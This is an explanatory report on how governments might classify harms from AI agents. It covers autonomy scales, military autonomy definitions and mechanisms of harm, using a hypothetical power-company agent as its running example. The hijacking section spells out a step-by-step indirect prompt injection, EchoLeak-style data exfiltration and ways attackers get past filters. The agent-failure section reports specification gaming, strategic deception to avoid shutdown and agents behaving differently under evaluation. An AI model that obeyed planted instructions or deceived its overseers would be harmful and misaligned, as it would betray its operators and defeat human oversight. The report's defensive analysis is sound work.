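# Typologies of agentic AI risk for national security

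## What is a typology of agentic AI risk for?

A typology of agentic AI risk is a set of categories for the harms that AI agents can cause. An AI agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI model connected to tools, memory and permissions so that it can plan and act towards a goal without continuous human direction. Governments categorise these harms because two events that look identical from the outside may need different people to deal with them.

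Suppose a regional electricity company uses an agent to maintain its computer network, and one night the agent disconnects the part of the network that the control room uses to monitor eleven substations. Engineers restore the connection by hand and revoke the agent's access, which is right whatever the cause. The next step depends on why the agent did it. If the engineer who supervises the agent ordered the shutdown out of a grudge, it is a matter for the police. If an outsider hid an instruction in a supplier's maintenance notice that the agent read, every other company whose agent reads those notices needs an urgent warning. It's also possible that nobody meant any harm, and the agent had been told to reduce network alarms and disconnected the segment that produced most of them. Investigators who look for an intruder will then find none, while the same badly worded goal stays in place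 at other sites.

### The parts of an agent

Six security agencies from the intelligence-sharing Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have described the components of an agentic AI system. Their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, was announced by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a system built around an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), which is a program trained on large amounts of text that can interpret a situation and propose what to do. The system also includes tools, such as a web browser or a server management console, along with outside data sources, a memory, and a planning workflow that turns a goal into steps. The designers give the agent permissions,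 or privileges, which determine what it may read, change or run. Some agents can start other agents to handle part of a job.

*Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that joins these parts, which developers call scaffolding. It writes prompts for the model, converts the model's answers into commands for other programs, and returns the results to the model. This cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gets stuck. In the electricity company's case, the model chose to disconnect a segment and a network tool disconnected it, but the damage was possible only because the company had given the agent permission to disconnect segments. The Five Eyes agencies treat an agent's permissions as directly determining how much risk it can introduce.

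A chatbot lacks the acting half of that cycle. It produces text, and a person decides whether to act on it. Toner and colleagues give the example of hacking. A chatbot can suggest tactics or write snippets of code, but it affects the world only through the person who uses them. A sufficiently capable agent could plan and carry out the intrusion after one high-level instruction. Specialists disagree about how much of this a system must do to count as agentic. The important change for classification is that an investigator can no longer assume that a person made a decision between the model's output and the damage.

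### Threat, vulnerability, hazard and risk

Much of the older vocabulary of security applies to agents, though imperfectly. The US Department of Homeland Security defined the terms in its *Risk Lexicon* (DHS 2010) because its branches had been using many of them inconsistently. A threat is a person, thing, action or event with the potential to do harm, such as a foreign intelligence unit that wants to black out the region and knows how. A vulnerability is a feature that leaves something open to attack or accident, such as the agent's standing permission to disable any segment. A hazard is a source of harm that, unlike a threat, is not directed at anybody or anything, such as the careless instruction about alarms.

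Risk is the potential for an unwanted outcome, which analysts judge by its likelihood and its consequences. The chance that the agent blinds the control room this year, taken together with the damage that would follow, is a risk. For attacks, DHS notes that analysts typically split the likelihood into two factors:

likelihood of a successful attack = likelihood that somebody attempts it × likelihood that an attempt succeeds

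The likelihood of an attempt represents the threat, and the likelihood of success represents the vulnerability.

These definitions overlap even without AI. DHS counts natural occurrences such as floods as threats, although nobody directs them, and gives cyber attacks as an example of an "intentional hazard". Agents pose a harder problem for the DHS distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive risks. In adaptive risks, people intend the harm and change their behaviour in response to defences. Non-adaptive risks come from sources that do not react, such as storms and technical faults. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. An agent that finds another route when one is blocked has reacted to a defence, although no person intended any harm, so it fits neither category well.

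National security is the protection of a state, its people and its institutions against harm grave enough to endanger them. A foreign government's use of an agent to copy defence plans would be a national security matter, unlike a shop's agent over-ordering stock. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power (including the regional grid), water, finance and health, whose loss would seriously damage a country's security, economy or public safety. Countries define the term differently. DHS observed that a Canadian government definition focuses on interdependent networks, while American homeland security officials use the term more broadly.

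### Typologies and taxonomies

People often use "typology" and "taxonomy" interchangeably. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other safety-critical industries, follows an international standard in basing typologies on abstract concepts and taxonomies on empirical data. Open Measure's *Taxonomy (Dictionary Entry)* quotes Bailey (1994) making the same distinction. People who build a typology choose dimensions in advance and combine their values, as aviation safety managers do when they divide the causes of human mistakes into latent conditions in the system and unsafe acts by individuals. People who build a taxonomy start from cases, as virologists do when they group viruses by genome, structure and manner of replication. However, the encyclopedia article *Typologies* says researchers arrive at types inductively, which sounds more like a taxonomy.

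In practice many schemes are hybrids. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks from the published literature, started with an existing taxonomy, tested it on a sample of risks and changed the categories where risks did not fit, repeating this over three rounds until the categories settled. The resulting taxonomy sorts each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused it), intent (whether the outcome was expected) and timing (before or after deployment).

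A government's choice between a typology and a taxonomy depends partly on how many incidents have been recorded. Officials with few recorded incidents have little from which to build a taxonomy and must reason from possibilities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* draws this conclusion for catastrophic AI risks. It recommends typologies for the ultimate harms, on which no data exist, and taxonomies for the sources of those harms, on which there are some data.

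Either kind of scheme should have categories that are mutually exclusive, so that each case fits only one, and collectively exhaustive, so that every case fits somewhere. A list of "foreign-built agents", "hijacked agents" and "agents in the power sector" meets neither requirement. A hijacked foreign-built agent in a power station fits all three categories, while a domestically built agent that deletes hospital records by mistake fits none. *The AI risk repository* achieves exhaustiveness by adding an "Other" option under entity, intent and timing. But officials learn little from a case filed under "Other", and a growing number of such cases suggests that the scheme lacks a category.

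Exclusiveness is harder to achieve. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agentic systems, lists three ways in which they fail: agent failure, external manipulation, and tool or resource malfunction, which includes compromised tools. In a scenario from the Five Eyes guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions through it, and approves payments. One official could reasonably record this as external manipulation and another as a tool malfunction, so their statistics would differ even though the events were the same. A rule of precedence would fix this, for instance that hostile interference always outranks a technical fault.

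### Mechanism, actor and consequence

Overlap also arises when a single list mixes causes with effects. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) criticizes *The AI risk repository* for this, because its second scheme, arranged by domain, places "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" alongside kinds of harm, although a system failure is a cause. It proposes classifying harms and risk sources separately. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* also separates how a system fails from the impact, but it calls the impact a "hazard", the word DHS uses for the source. Officials who merged records from the two vocabularies without noticing the difference would file causes among effects.

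For national security purposes, three dimensions cover most of what officials need to know. One is the mechanism, which is how an agent comes to cause harm. In misuse, a person directs an agent to cause harm. In hijacking, an outsider turns someone else's agent against its owner or others. In agent failure, the agent causes harm through its own error or conduct, with no attacker involved. This includes unsanctioned action, where the agent acts outside the scope set by the people who run it. Structural risk arises from interactions among systems, organisations or states, and can't be traced to one agent or person. For example, the agents of a dozen power companies might all shift load at the same moment and overload a shared line.

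The actor dimension records whether a state, a criminal group, a lone individual, an insider or nobody was behind a hostile act. The consequence dimension records what was lost. DHS commonly measures human, economic, mission and psychological consequences. At the electricity company, these might be injuries, lost trade, an inability to supply power, and customers who no longer trust the supply.

| Event | Mechanism | Actor | Consequence |
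|---|---|---|---|
| The supervising engineer orders the shutdown | Misuse | Insider | Control room loses sight of eleven substations |
| An outsider plants an instruction in a maintenance notice | Hijacking | Unknown at first | Control room loses sight of eleven substations |
| The agent disconnects a segment to reduce alarms | Agent failure | None | Control room loses sight of eleven substations |
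| An attacker approves payments through a procurement agent | Hijacking | Unknown at first | Financial loss |

Mechanism and actor are not fully independent, since agent failure by definition has no attacker. They should still be recorded separately, because a foreign state and a teenager can hijack an agent by the same route but call for very different responses. The boundaries between categories also need careful definition. In another of the Five Eyes scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the request came from outside the privileged IT group. The insider works for the organisation, so this is not quite hijacking, but he had no right to instruct the agent. Whoever writes the definitions must decide whether hijacking depends on the attacker's employment or on his authority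 over the agent.

### What governments do with the categories

The most immediate use of a typology is to decide which body is responsible for each kind of risk. Misuse by an insider would probably fall to the police, hijacking by a foreign state to cyber security and intelligence agencies, and agent failure to the sector's regulator and the system's developer. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations handle AI security within existing cyber security frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline, which would make a cyber security agency the natural first contact. That seems sensible for hijacking, but less clearly right for the case of the agent that silenced its own alarms, which was closer to an industrial accident than to an attack.

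Officials will often have to assign a case before they know its mechanism. In the procurement scenario, the attacker operates under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late. At first, a hijacked agent and one that has made a mistake may leave much the same records. The typology therefore needs a provisional category for "mechanism undetermined", and some body has to be responsible for the case until the mechanism is known.

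Categories also help governments to rank priorities, and a worked example in the DHS lexicon shows how much can depend on them. The invented figures give a 5% chance that somebody attempts an attack, a 10% chance that staff fail to stop it and a 30% chance that security equipment fails as well. Multiplied together, they make the chance of a successful attack 0.15%. A natural disaster, with a probability of 20%, could damage the same system. The overall probability of damage is then

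1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.0015) = 0.2012

or about 20%. Halving the failure rate of the security equipment would bring it down only to 20.06%. An official who saw the total without the breakdown might buy the equipment anyway. The same could happen with agents if a budget for stopping hijackers rested on a total made up mostly of ordinary errors. Likelihood alone cannot settle the ranking, however. DHS cautions that where human volition is involved, the probability of an event may depend on its consequences, because an attacker can pick a target for the damage that its loss would do.

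To count incidents, officials must first decide what qualifies as one. DHS defines an incident as an occurrence caused by human action or natural phenomena, so an agent's unsanctioned action counts only if officials attribute it to the people who deployed the agent. Officials must also choose the unit of counting, since one poisoned maintenance notice that disables agents at forty utilities could be one incident or forty. Finally, they need to compare the count with the amount of activity. In a DHS illustration, car accidents fall from 800 one year to 100 the next, but trips fall from 100,000 to 10,000, so the accident rate rises from 0.8% to 1%. With agents, the opposite mistake is more likely, which is to read a rising count as a rising rate when it reflects only that more agents are in use.

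Finally, a category can trigger legal duties. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a test of how safely agents behave over a series of requests, takes some of its scenarios from the EU's AI Act, whose Annex III lists high-risk contexts including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. One such scenario might have an agent modify an operational safety procedure. Under a classification by context, an agent with safety functions on a grid could be classified as high-risk on the day the company installs it. A duty to report an incident, by contrast, begins only after the incident. It would be better to tie that duty to the consequence than to the mechanism, because the company can often see the consequence within the hour, while investigators may take months to establish the mechanism.

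## Which systems count as agentic, and how autonomous are they?

Officials need a definition of "AI agent" before they can classify incidents under that term, but the companies that sell agents don't agree on one. *Lost in Definition*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) brief by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, compares leading firms' published definitions on seven features: whether the system acts autonomously on a person's guidance, depends on an LLM, learns from feedback, has a memory, breaks a request down into tasks, collaborates with people or other systems, and takes in data about its surroundings. Only autonomy appeared in every definition. Firms gave the other six different weight or left some out.

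Even on autonomy, the definitions agree only partly. IBM and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) both describe a spectrum from simple agents that follow strict rules to agents that update their own behaviour. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but McKinsey, the consultancy, suggests that anyone who has asked an AI model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent. A count of the agents in a ministry would therefore include all its chatbots under McKinsey's definition and none under OpenAI's.

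CSIS may overstate the disagreement, since a firm that doesn't mention memory hasn't necessarily ruled it out. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of legal definitions, uses technical documentation from six developers (Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta). It combines the points on which they most clearly agree into one definition, built around pursuing goals, perceiving context and planning. The trade publication PPC Land reported a similar core in the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. All 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, and autonomy is also common, but only four mention data and input.

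A broad definition of an agent is probably enough for recording incidents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This excludes a chatbot that only writes sonnets and includes the electricity company's network agent, and officials can apply it without settling whether learning or memory is essential. But it also covers both an agent that books meeting rooms and one that can disconnect substations, so officials still need a way to grade the systems it includes.

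### What CSIS thinks loose definitions cost

CSIS sees loose use of the label "agentic" as harmful in three areas of government work. In testing, no standard evaluation is possible if the label covers both a simple preprogrammed script and a fully autonomous decision support system. In procurement, a vendor can satisfy a request for "agentic capabilities" in name only, and the buyer may receive little more than a chatbot, or a system with more autonomy than anyone realised. In oversight, evaluators can't tell which safety cases or legal reviews apply, and a vendor can avoid scrutiny by marketing a powerful tool-using system as a simple assistant. These risks are plausible, but CSIS supports them with hypothetical cases and doesn't document a contract that went wrong.

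The brief traces part of the confusion to three philosophical views of agency, which lead officials to inspect different things. On the internalist view, agency is a property of the technical system, so officials run benchmarks on the model, test its robustness and add technical guardrails. On the embodied view, agency can't be separated from a system's interaction with its environment, so officials examine the platform in realistic conditions, as a navy does when it checks whether an undersea vehicle can cope with unpredictable currents. On the relational view, agency emerges from the way technology, people and institutions fit together, so officials look at workflows, training, incentives and chains of responsibility.

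At the electricity company, an internalist inspector would test how well the model diagnoses network faults. An inspector with an embodied view would run the agent on a replica of the network. A relational inspector would check who can overrule the agent at night, and whether the engineers still read the alarms now that the agent handles them.

CSIS prefers the relational view for national security because defence organisations will mostly use agents inside command structures and planning staffs. Its example is a military organisation that deploys a "simple planning assistant" and later discovers that the tool has altered the planning cycle, reduced debate about the options and left it unclear whether the staff or the AI system is responsible for a flawed decision. A model benchmark would not detect these changes. The six questions in CSIS's proposed taxonomy are meant to identify them before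 deployment. The answers below are for the electricity company's agent.

| CSIS's heading | What officials would establish | The network agent |
|---|---|---|
| Positionality in workflows | Whether the system generates options, routes information or executes decisions | Executes decisions |
| Authority delegation | What it may initiate and what needs human approval | Disconnects segments alone; needs approval to install software |
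| Teaming structure | Whether it works with people, with other agents or both | One agent and one engineer on shift |
| Accountability mapping | Who is responsible when it acts | Unclear between the company and the developer |
| Temporal scope | How earlier design and workflow choices shape its outputs | A manager set the goal of fewer alarms months ago |
| Human practice | Which human routines it disrupts, and how | Engineers check the alarms less often |

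With the answers on delegation and temporal scope, the company would have foreseen the night it lost sight of eleven substations. But the questions have no fixed set of answers to choose from, so if two agencies respond in free text, nobody can count or compare the results. CSIS leaves standardising the answers to others. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Office of Management and Budget define a simple schema together, and that defence agencies tag every new programme involving planning, acting or tool use.

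CSIS also recommends that vendors supply "agent capability sheets" and that test plans be based on their contents. Highly autonomous agents that interact with critical systems would undergo scenario tests, red teaming (in which testers play the attacker) and exercises with the staff who will use them. Advisory tools could undergo less testing. CSIS would keep benchmarks and platform certification as parts of a wider relational framework.

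### Scales for AI agents

Researchers have published several scales for describing how much authority is delegated to a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. Their own scale runs from a system that can perform a single automated task (A.1), through one that can perform a range of them (A.2), to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control (A.5). *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) presents agency as a sliding scale on which people cede more control as the system becomes more autonomous.

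Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Their five levels follow the user's role, and an engineer working with a network agent could occupy any of them:

- L1, operator. The engineer plans the maintenance and makes the decisions. The agent helps on request, and if it suggests a command, it doesn't run the command until the engineer approves.
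- L2, collaborator. Both of them plan and work, often in parallel. The engineer can edit the agent's plan directly and take over its work at any time.
- L3, consultant. The agent takes the lead in planning and works for long stretches, consulting the engineer for expertise and preferences. The engineer can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take the controls.
- L4, approver. The agent contacts the engineer only when it can't proceed, needs a password, or reaches a consequential action that requires approval. The engineer can specify some of these actions in advance.
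- L5, observer. The engineer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise influence the work.

The step from L4 to L5 may be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent carries risks similar to an L5 agent's if a user can unblock it with a simple approval. They also worry that disengaged users will approve actions without reading them. An engineer who gets forty requests a night might do this.

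*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) ranks agents' autonomy on a scale from L0 to L5. L0 amounts to hard-coding a task, and L1 is support. At L2, an agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. At L3, it has full autonomy in some conditions and, importantly, can decide when to transfer control to a person. At L5, it has full autonomy in all conditions.

### Human in, on or out of the loop

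Military writers had terms for degrees of autonomy long before language models could use tools. With a human "in the loop", a weapon can't strike until a person decides it should. With a human "on the loop", the weapon acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody supervises it.

The Department of Defense sets out the official American categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subtype that lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions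 Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the semi-autonomous category with a human in the loop and the operator-supervised category with a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon without a supervisor would be the nearest match for a human out of the loop, though the directive has no separate name for such a weapon.

Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised its 2012 definition. The change seems to matter little, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

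These categories affect which weapons need senior approval. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised ones, such as systems that defend a base against a mass of incoming missiles.

A developer therefore has a reason to care where the boundary lies, but it is vague in places. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, whereas a general class, such as one model of tank, does not. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it's unclear whether they are still pursuing targets that a person selected.

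The larger problem for agents is the directive's scope, which excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system. An agent that breaks into a foreign power grid falls outside the directive, however autonomous the agent is. Planning agents are harder to classify. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes an emerging "agentic warfare" in which agents take on larger roles in intelligence, logistics, planning and decision-making. Just Security finds it unclear where such uses would fall in the Pentagon's categories, since the important decision may come well before anyone fires a weapon.

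The directive's wording may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, and the deadline for the update is 3 September 2026.

Officials who use both the military terms and the scale by Feng and colleagues can easily mistake one for the other. The military categories depend on who chooses the target, while the scale depends on the user's part in the whole job. A weapon that finds and tracks targets but waits for a person to choose among them is in the Pentagon's least autonomous category. An office agent that does all its own planning and stops only for approval of consequential actions works in much the same way, yet it is at L4, one level below the top. An L5 agent still has an off-switch,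 so its user is arguably on the loop, and the scale has no level for an agent that nobody can stop.

### Grading the network agent

Suppose the electricity company's agent plans its own work each night, may disconnect any segment without asking, and needs an engineer's approval only to install software. It is an L4 agent on the scale by Feng and colleagues, because the engineer acts as an approver.

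An agent that cuts off the control room to reduce alarms, and never refers the decision to an engineer, is probably L2 on Mirsky's scale. It has the same weakness as the agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which could send email, run commands and manage files. The study graded them L2 because they couldn't reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. Getting stuck and waiting for help wasn't enough for L3, which requires an agent to monitor its own limits and initiate the handover.

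The grades also respond to different changes in the set-up:

| Set-up | Feng and colleagues | Mirsky |
|---|---|---|
| Agent consults the engineer on its plan and at intervals during the work | L3 | L2 |
| Agent needs approval only to install software | L4 | L2 |
| No approvals; the engineer has logs and an off-switch | L5 | L2 |
| Approval only to install software, but the agent reliably hands over faults beyond its competence | L4 | L3 |

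In the first three rows, the company changes the engineer's role but not the agent's judgement. In the last row, the agent's judgement improves while the engineer's role stays the same. The pairing of L4 with L2 is worrying because the company has allowed the agent to act alone and the agent can't tell when it shouldn't. An official who saw only the L2 would think the agent was limited, and averaging the two numbers would give a meaningless figure.

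### Can anyone grade a model by itself?

The same model could be used in each of the first three rows, which supports a common objection to grading models at all, that autonomy is a property of a deployment and its permissions. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by describing how one imaginary agent, with a fixed model, tools and environment, would behave at each of their five levels. They propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the maximum level at which an agent can operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

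Others have built the same separation into their methods. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores the code that runs an agent for its impact and for the oversight it provides. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) sorts agents into five capability levels, with C3 agents comparable to junior operators and C4 agents to senior ones. The organisation then decides separately how much autonomy to allow, using capability as one input.

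Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, and that the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet in 2023 Anduril's chief executive described a procedure in which the operator makes the final decision to engage. The drone could therefore operate as an autonomous weapon, but it is reportedly used as a semi-autonomous one.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic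 reasons that improved capability alone would have produced sharp jumps. This is one company's data on its own product, collected while the user base was growing quickly, and the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still paying attention even as they used automatic approval more.

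The model is still relevant, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic trains its models to do this. The model keeps this training in every deployment, although Anthropic admits that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Mirsky's L3 depends on this kind of ability, which a company can't create just by changing permissions.

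Capability and autonomy are hard to separate in testing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues propose an alternative in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, testers add a little more user involvement each round until it reaches that rate. The involvement it needed determines its autonomy level. But an unreliable agent would fail the first round and be rated L4 or lower, even if its owner runs it unsupervised. Such a rating is misleading in a risk register, because unreliable agents running unsupervised are the main concern.

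After an incident, officials most need to know whether a person had to decide before the agent acted. They can't determine that from a model's score, so the objection holds for this question.

### Recording autonomy in a typology

A typology should therefore treat autonomy as a property of a deployment, or preferably of a single action within it. "L4" describes the network agent's working arrangements as a whole, which leaves out that the agent needed approval to install software but not to black out the control room's screens. An incident record could have separate entries for what the agent was capable of, what the company permitted it to do, and how people actually supervised it. In the electricity case, the second entry would record the agent's standing permission to disconnect any segment. The third would record that the engineer could have revoked the agent's access but learned of the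 problem only when the screens went blank.

Typologies also need to separate an agent's autonomy from the severity of the harm it could cause. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can do very little damage. An agent that waits for approval before every action could do a great deal of damage if it controls a regional power grid and the person approving its actions is tired.

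Any of these entries can change. A user can turn on automatic approval halfway through a job, and an administrator can add a tool later. Investigators need the settings that applied when the agent acted, and they will have them only if the company logged each change.

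## How does an AI agent come to cause harm?

The electricity company's settings on the night of the blackout show that its network agent had permission to disconnect any segment. They don't explain why the agent used that permission, because an agent can come to cause harm through different mechanisms. Each mechanism involves different people and software, so a control that blocks one may have no effect on another.

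### Misuse

In misuse, the agent does what its user wants. A person decides to do harm, gets access to a capable agent and gives it a goal. The agent breaks the goal into steps and carries them out with its tools.

The model's developer usually has the earliest chance to stop misuse, by closing the account or training the model to refuse. Attackers respond with jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safety restrictions. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, point out that jailbreaking an agent can affect its later plans and actions as well as make it produce prohibited text.

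A developer can do little to stop an attacker who has a copy of the model. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) cites research showing that basic fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) can remove all the safety guardrails from an openly released model. The attacker can then run the model on private computers, where there is no account for the developer to close. The remaining defense is the target's own security, which has to stop the agent much as it would stop a human intruder.

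Insiders are easier to constrain because their employer controls the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations require a person to approve any request to delete logs, and that they run agents in isolated environments where they can't write to logs. Either measure could have protected the firewall logs in the agencies' scenario of the insider and the software-patching agent, even if nobody suspected the insider.

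### Hijacking

A hijacker uses someone else's agent, often without contacting it directly. The best-known method is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the agent will later retrieve, such as a web page, an email or a file. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instructions through the agent's own input channel.) Indirect injection works because the model processes retrieved material along with its owner's instructions, and either can influence what it does next.

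At the electricity company, the attack through a supplier's maintenance notice would go like this:

1. The attacker adds a sentence to the notice, telling any maintenance agent to disconnect a certain segment.
2. The agent retrieves the notice as part of its normal work, and the scaffolding copies the text into the model's prompt.
3. The model treats the sentence as an instruction, although it came from a stranger.
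4. The model asks the network tool to disconnect the segment.
5. The tool checks the agent's permission, finds it valid and carries out the command.

The last step is an example of the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The attacker had no right to disconnect anything, but the agent did. This problem is distinct from prompt injection, which concerns how an instruction reaches the agent.

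Hidden instructions and the misuse of another's authority can each occur without the other. The Five Eyes agencies mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A junior official could read a minister's diary just by asking such a bot, with no hidden text involved. A hidden instruction can also make a chatbot give a misleading answer without using anyone else's authority.

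*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and sorts six attack routes against AI agents by the access the attacker needs. An outsider can plant instructions in external content, plant false data that contains no instructions (such as a wrong value for a payment), or tamper with a tool's description or code. Someone who controls part of the user's input can inject instructions directly. An attacker with access to the agent's internals can put a backdoor in the model or false knowledge in its memory. Kim and colleagues consider internal access the most dangerous but less practical to obtain.

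Poisoned memory also makes clean-up harder. Baek and colleagues note that the compromise may outlast the original contact and influence later tasks. The supplier could correct its notice in March, and the agent could still act in June on what it had stored.

Kim and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of an attack. The attacker sends a business email containing a malicious document. The agent's retrieval software takes in the document, and sensitive data ends up on the attacker's server without the user doing anything. A general technique for extracting data is to make the agent produce a web address that contains the data. If the software fetches such addresses automatically, the request itself delivers the data.

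The electricity company could try to stop the attack at several points. At step 2, it could filter incoming text for malicious instructions. Kim and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to model-based filters often get past them, while hand-written rules take a lot of effort and generalise poorly. Between steps 2 and 4, the company could use information flow control, which labels data by how far it can be trusted and tracks those labels as the agent works. The system would then refuse any disconnection that depended on untrusted text. But the agent is meant to act on suppliers' notices, so a strict rule would also block genuine maintenance.

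At step 5, the company could narrow the agent's permissions or require an engineer to approve each disconnection. This seems the best place for the most important control because it can work even when the model has been completely fooled, although approval depends on the engineer reading the request.

Some attackers bypass the model by stealing the secret key that an agent uses to identify itself to other programs. They can then send commands in the agent's name, and investigators will find that name on every command even though the agent sent none of them. This is closer to impersonation than to hijacking, and a typology should specify where it belongs.

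### Agent failure

An agent can cause harm during ordinary work by achieving the goal a manager set in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots. This improves uptime but makes the system easier to attack. The network agent that disconnected a segment to reduce alarms made the same kind of mistake.

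Other failures begin with false information. Language models sometimes hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, and an agent may act on one before anyone reads it. For instance, a programming agent may try to install a software package that doesn't exist. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register malicious packages under the names that models most often invent. The agent's error then leads it to the attacker's code, so an investigator could reasonably record the case as either agent failure or hijacking.

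Agents may also mislead the people who run them. The Five Eyes agencies warn that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which could include misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown or concealing a vulnerability they have found. The agencies add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. That would make a clean test result weaker evidence than it appears, which matters because testing before deployment is one of the main opportunities to catch a failure.

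Filters for malicious text can't stop failures that involve no such text. The agencies recommend other controls, such as testing agents for loopholes, giving them explicit "do-not-do" rules, extending their access in phases, and making them stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. A rule against disconnecting the control room might have prevented the blackout, but someone would have had to anticipate that action. A tested way of reversing the agent's changes requires less foresight. It can shorten a failure but not prevent it, and it doesn't help when the damage is irreversible.

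Researchers who study attacks tend to cover this mechanism only in part. Baek and colleagues include deceptive behaviour by agents when an attacker has induced it, implanted it or could exploit it, but they do not count general alignment failures as attacks. That scope makes sense for a survey of security threats, but a government that adopted their taxonomy unchanged would have no obvious category for an agent that went wrong by itself.

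### Structural risk

Until 2019, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They proposed a third perspective, structure, which covers how AI changes the environment in which people make decisions and how that environment affects AI.

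One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

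Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest distinguishing structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking whether changing one person's behaviour could significantly reduce the chance of harm. It could in a case of misuse or accident, but in many structural cases the risk would remain much the same. They compare structural cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

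If several governments come to believe that AI helps attackers in cyberspace more than defenders, each has a reason to break into its rivals' networks before a crisis begins. Rivals that find an intrusion might escalate because they can't tell whether it is a precaution or the start of an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry about this kind of pressure, and point out that AI can do harm this way even when no system malfunctions. A victim might still record each intrusion as misuse by a foreign state, but a resulting war would be harder to attribute to any single intrusion.

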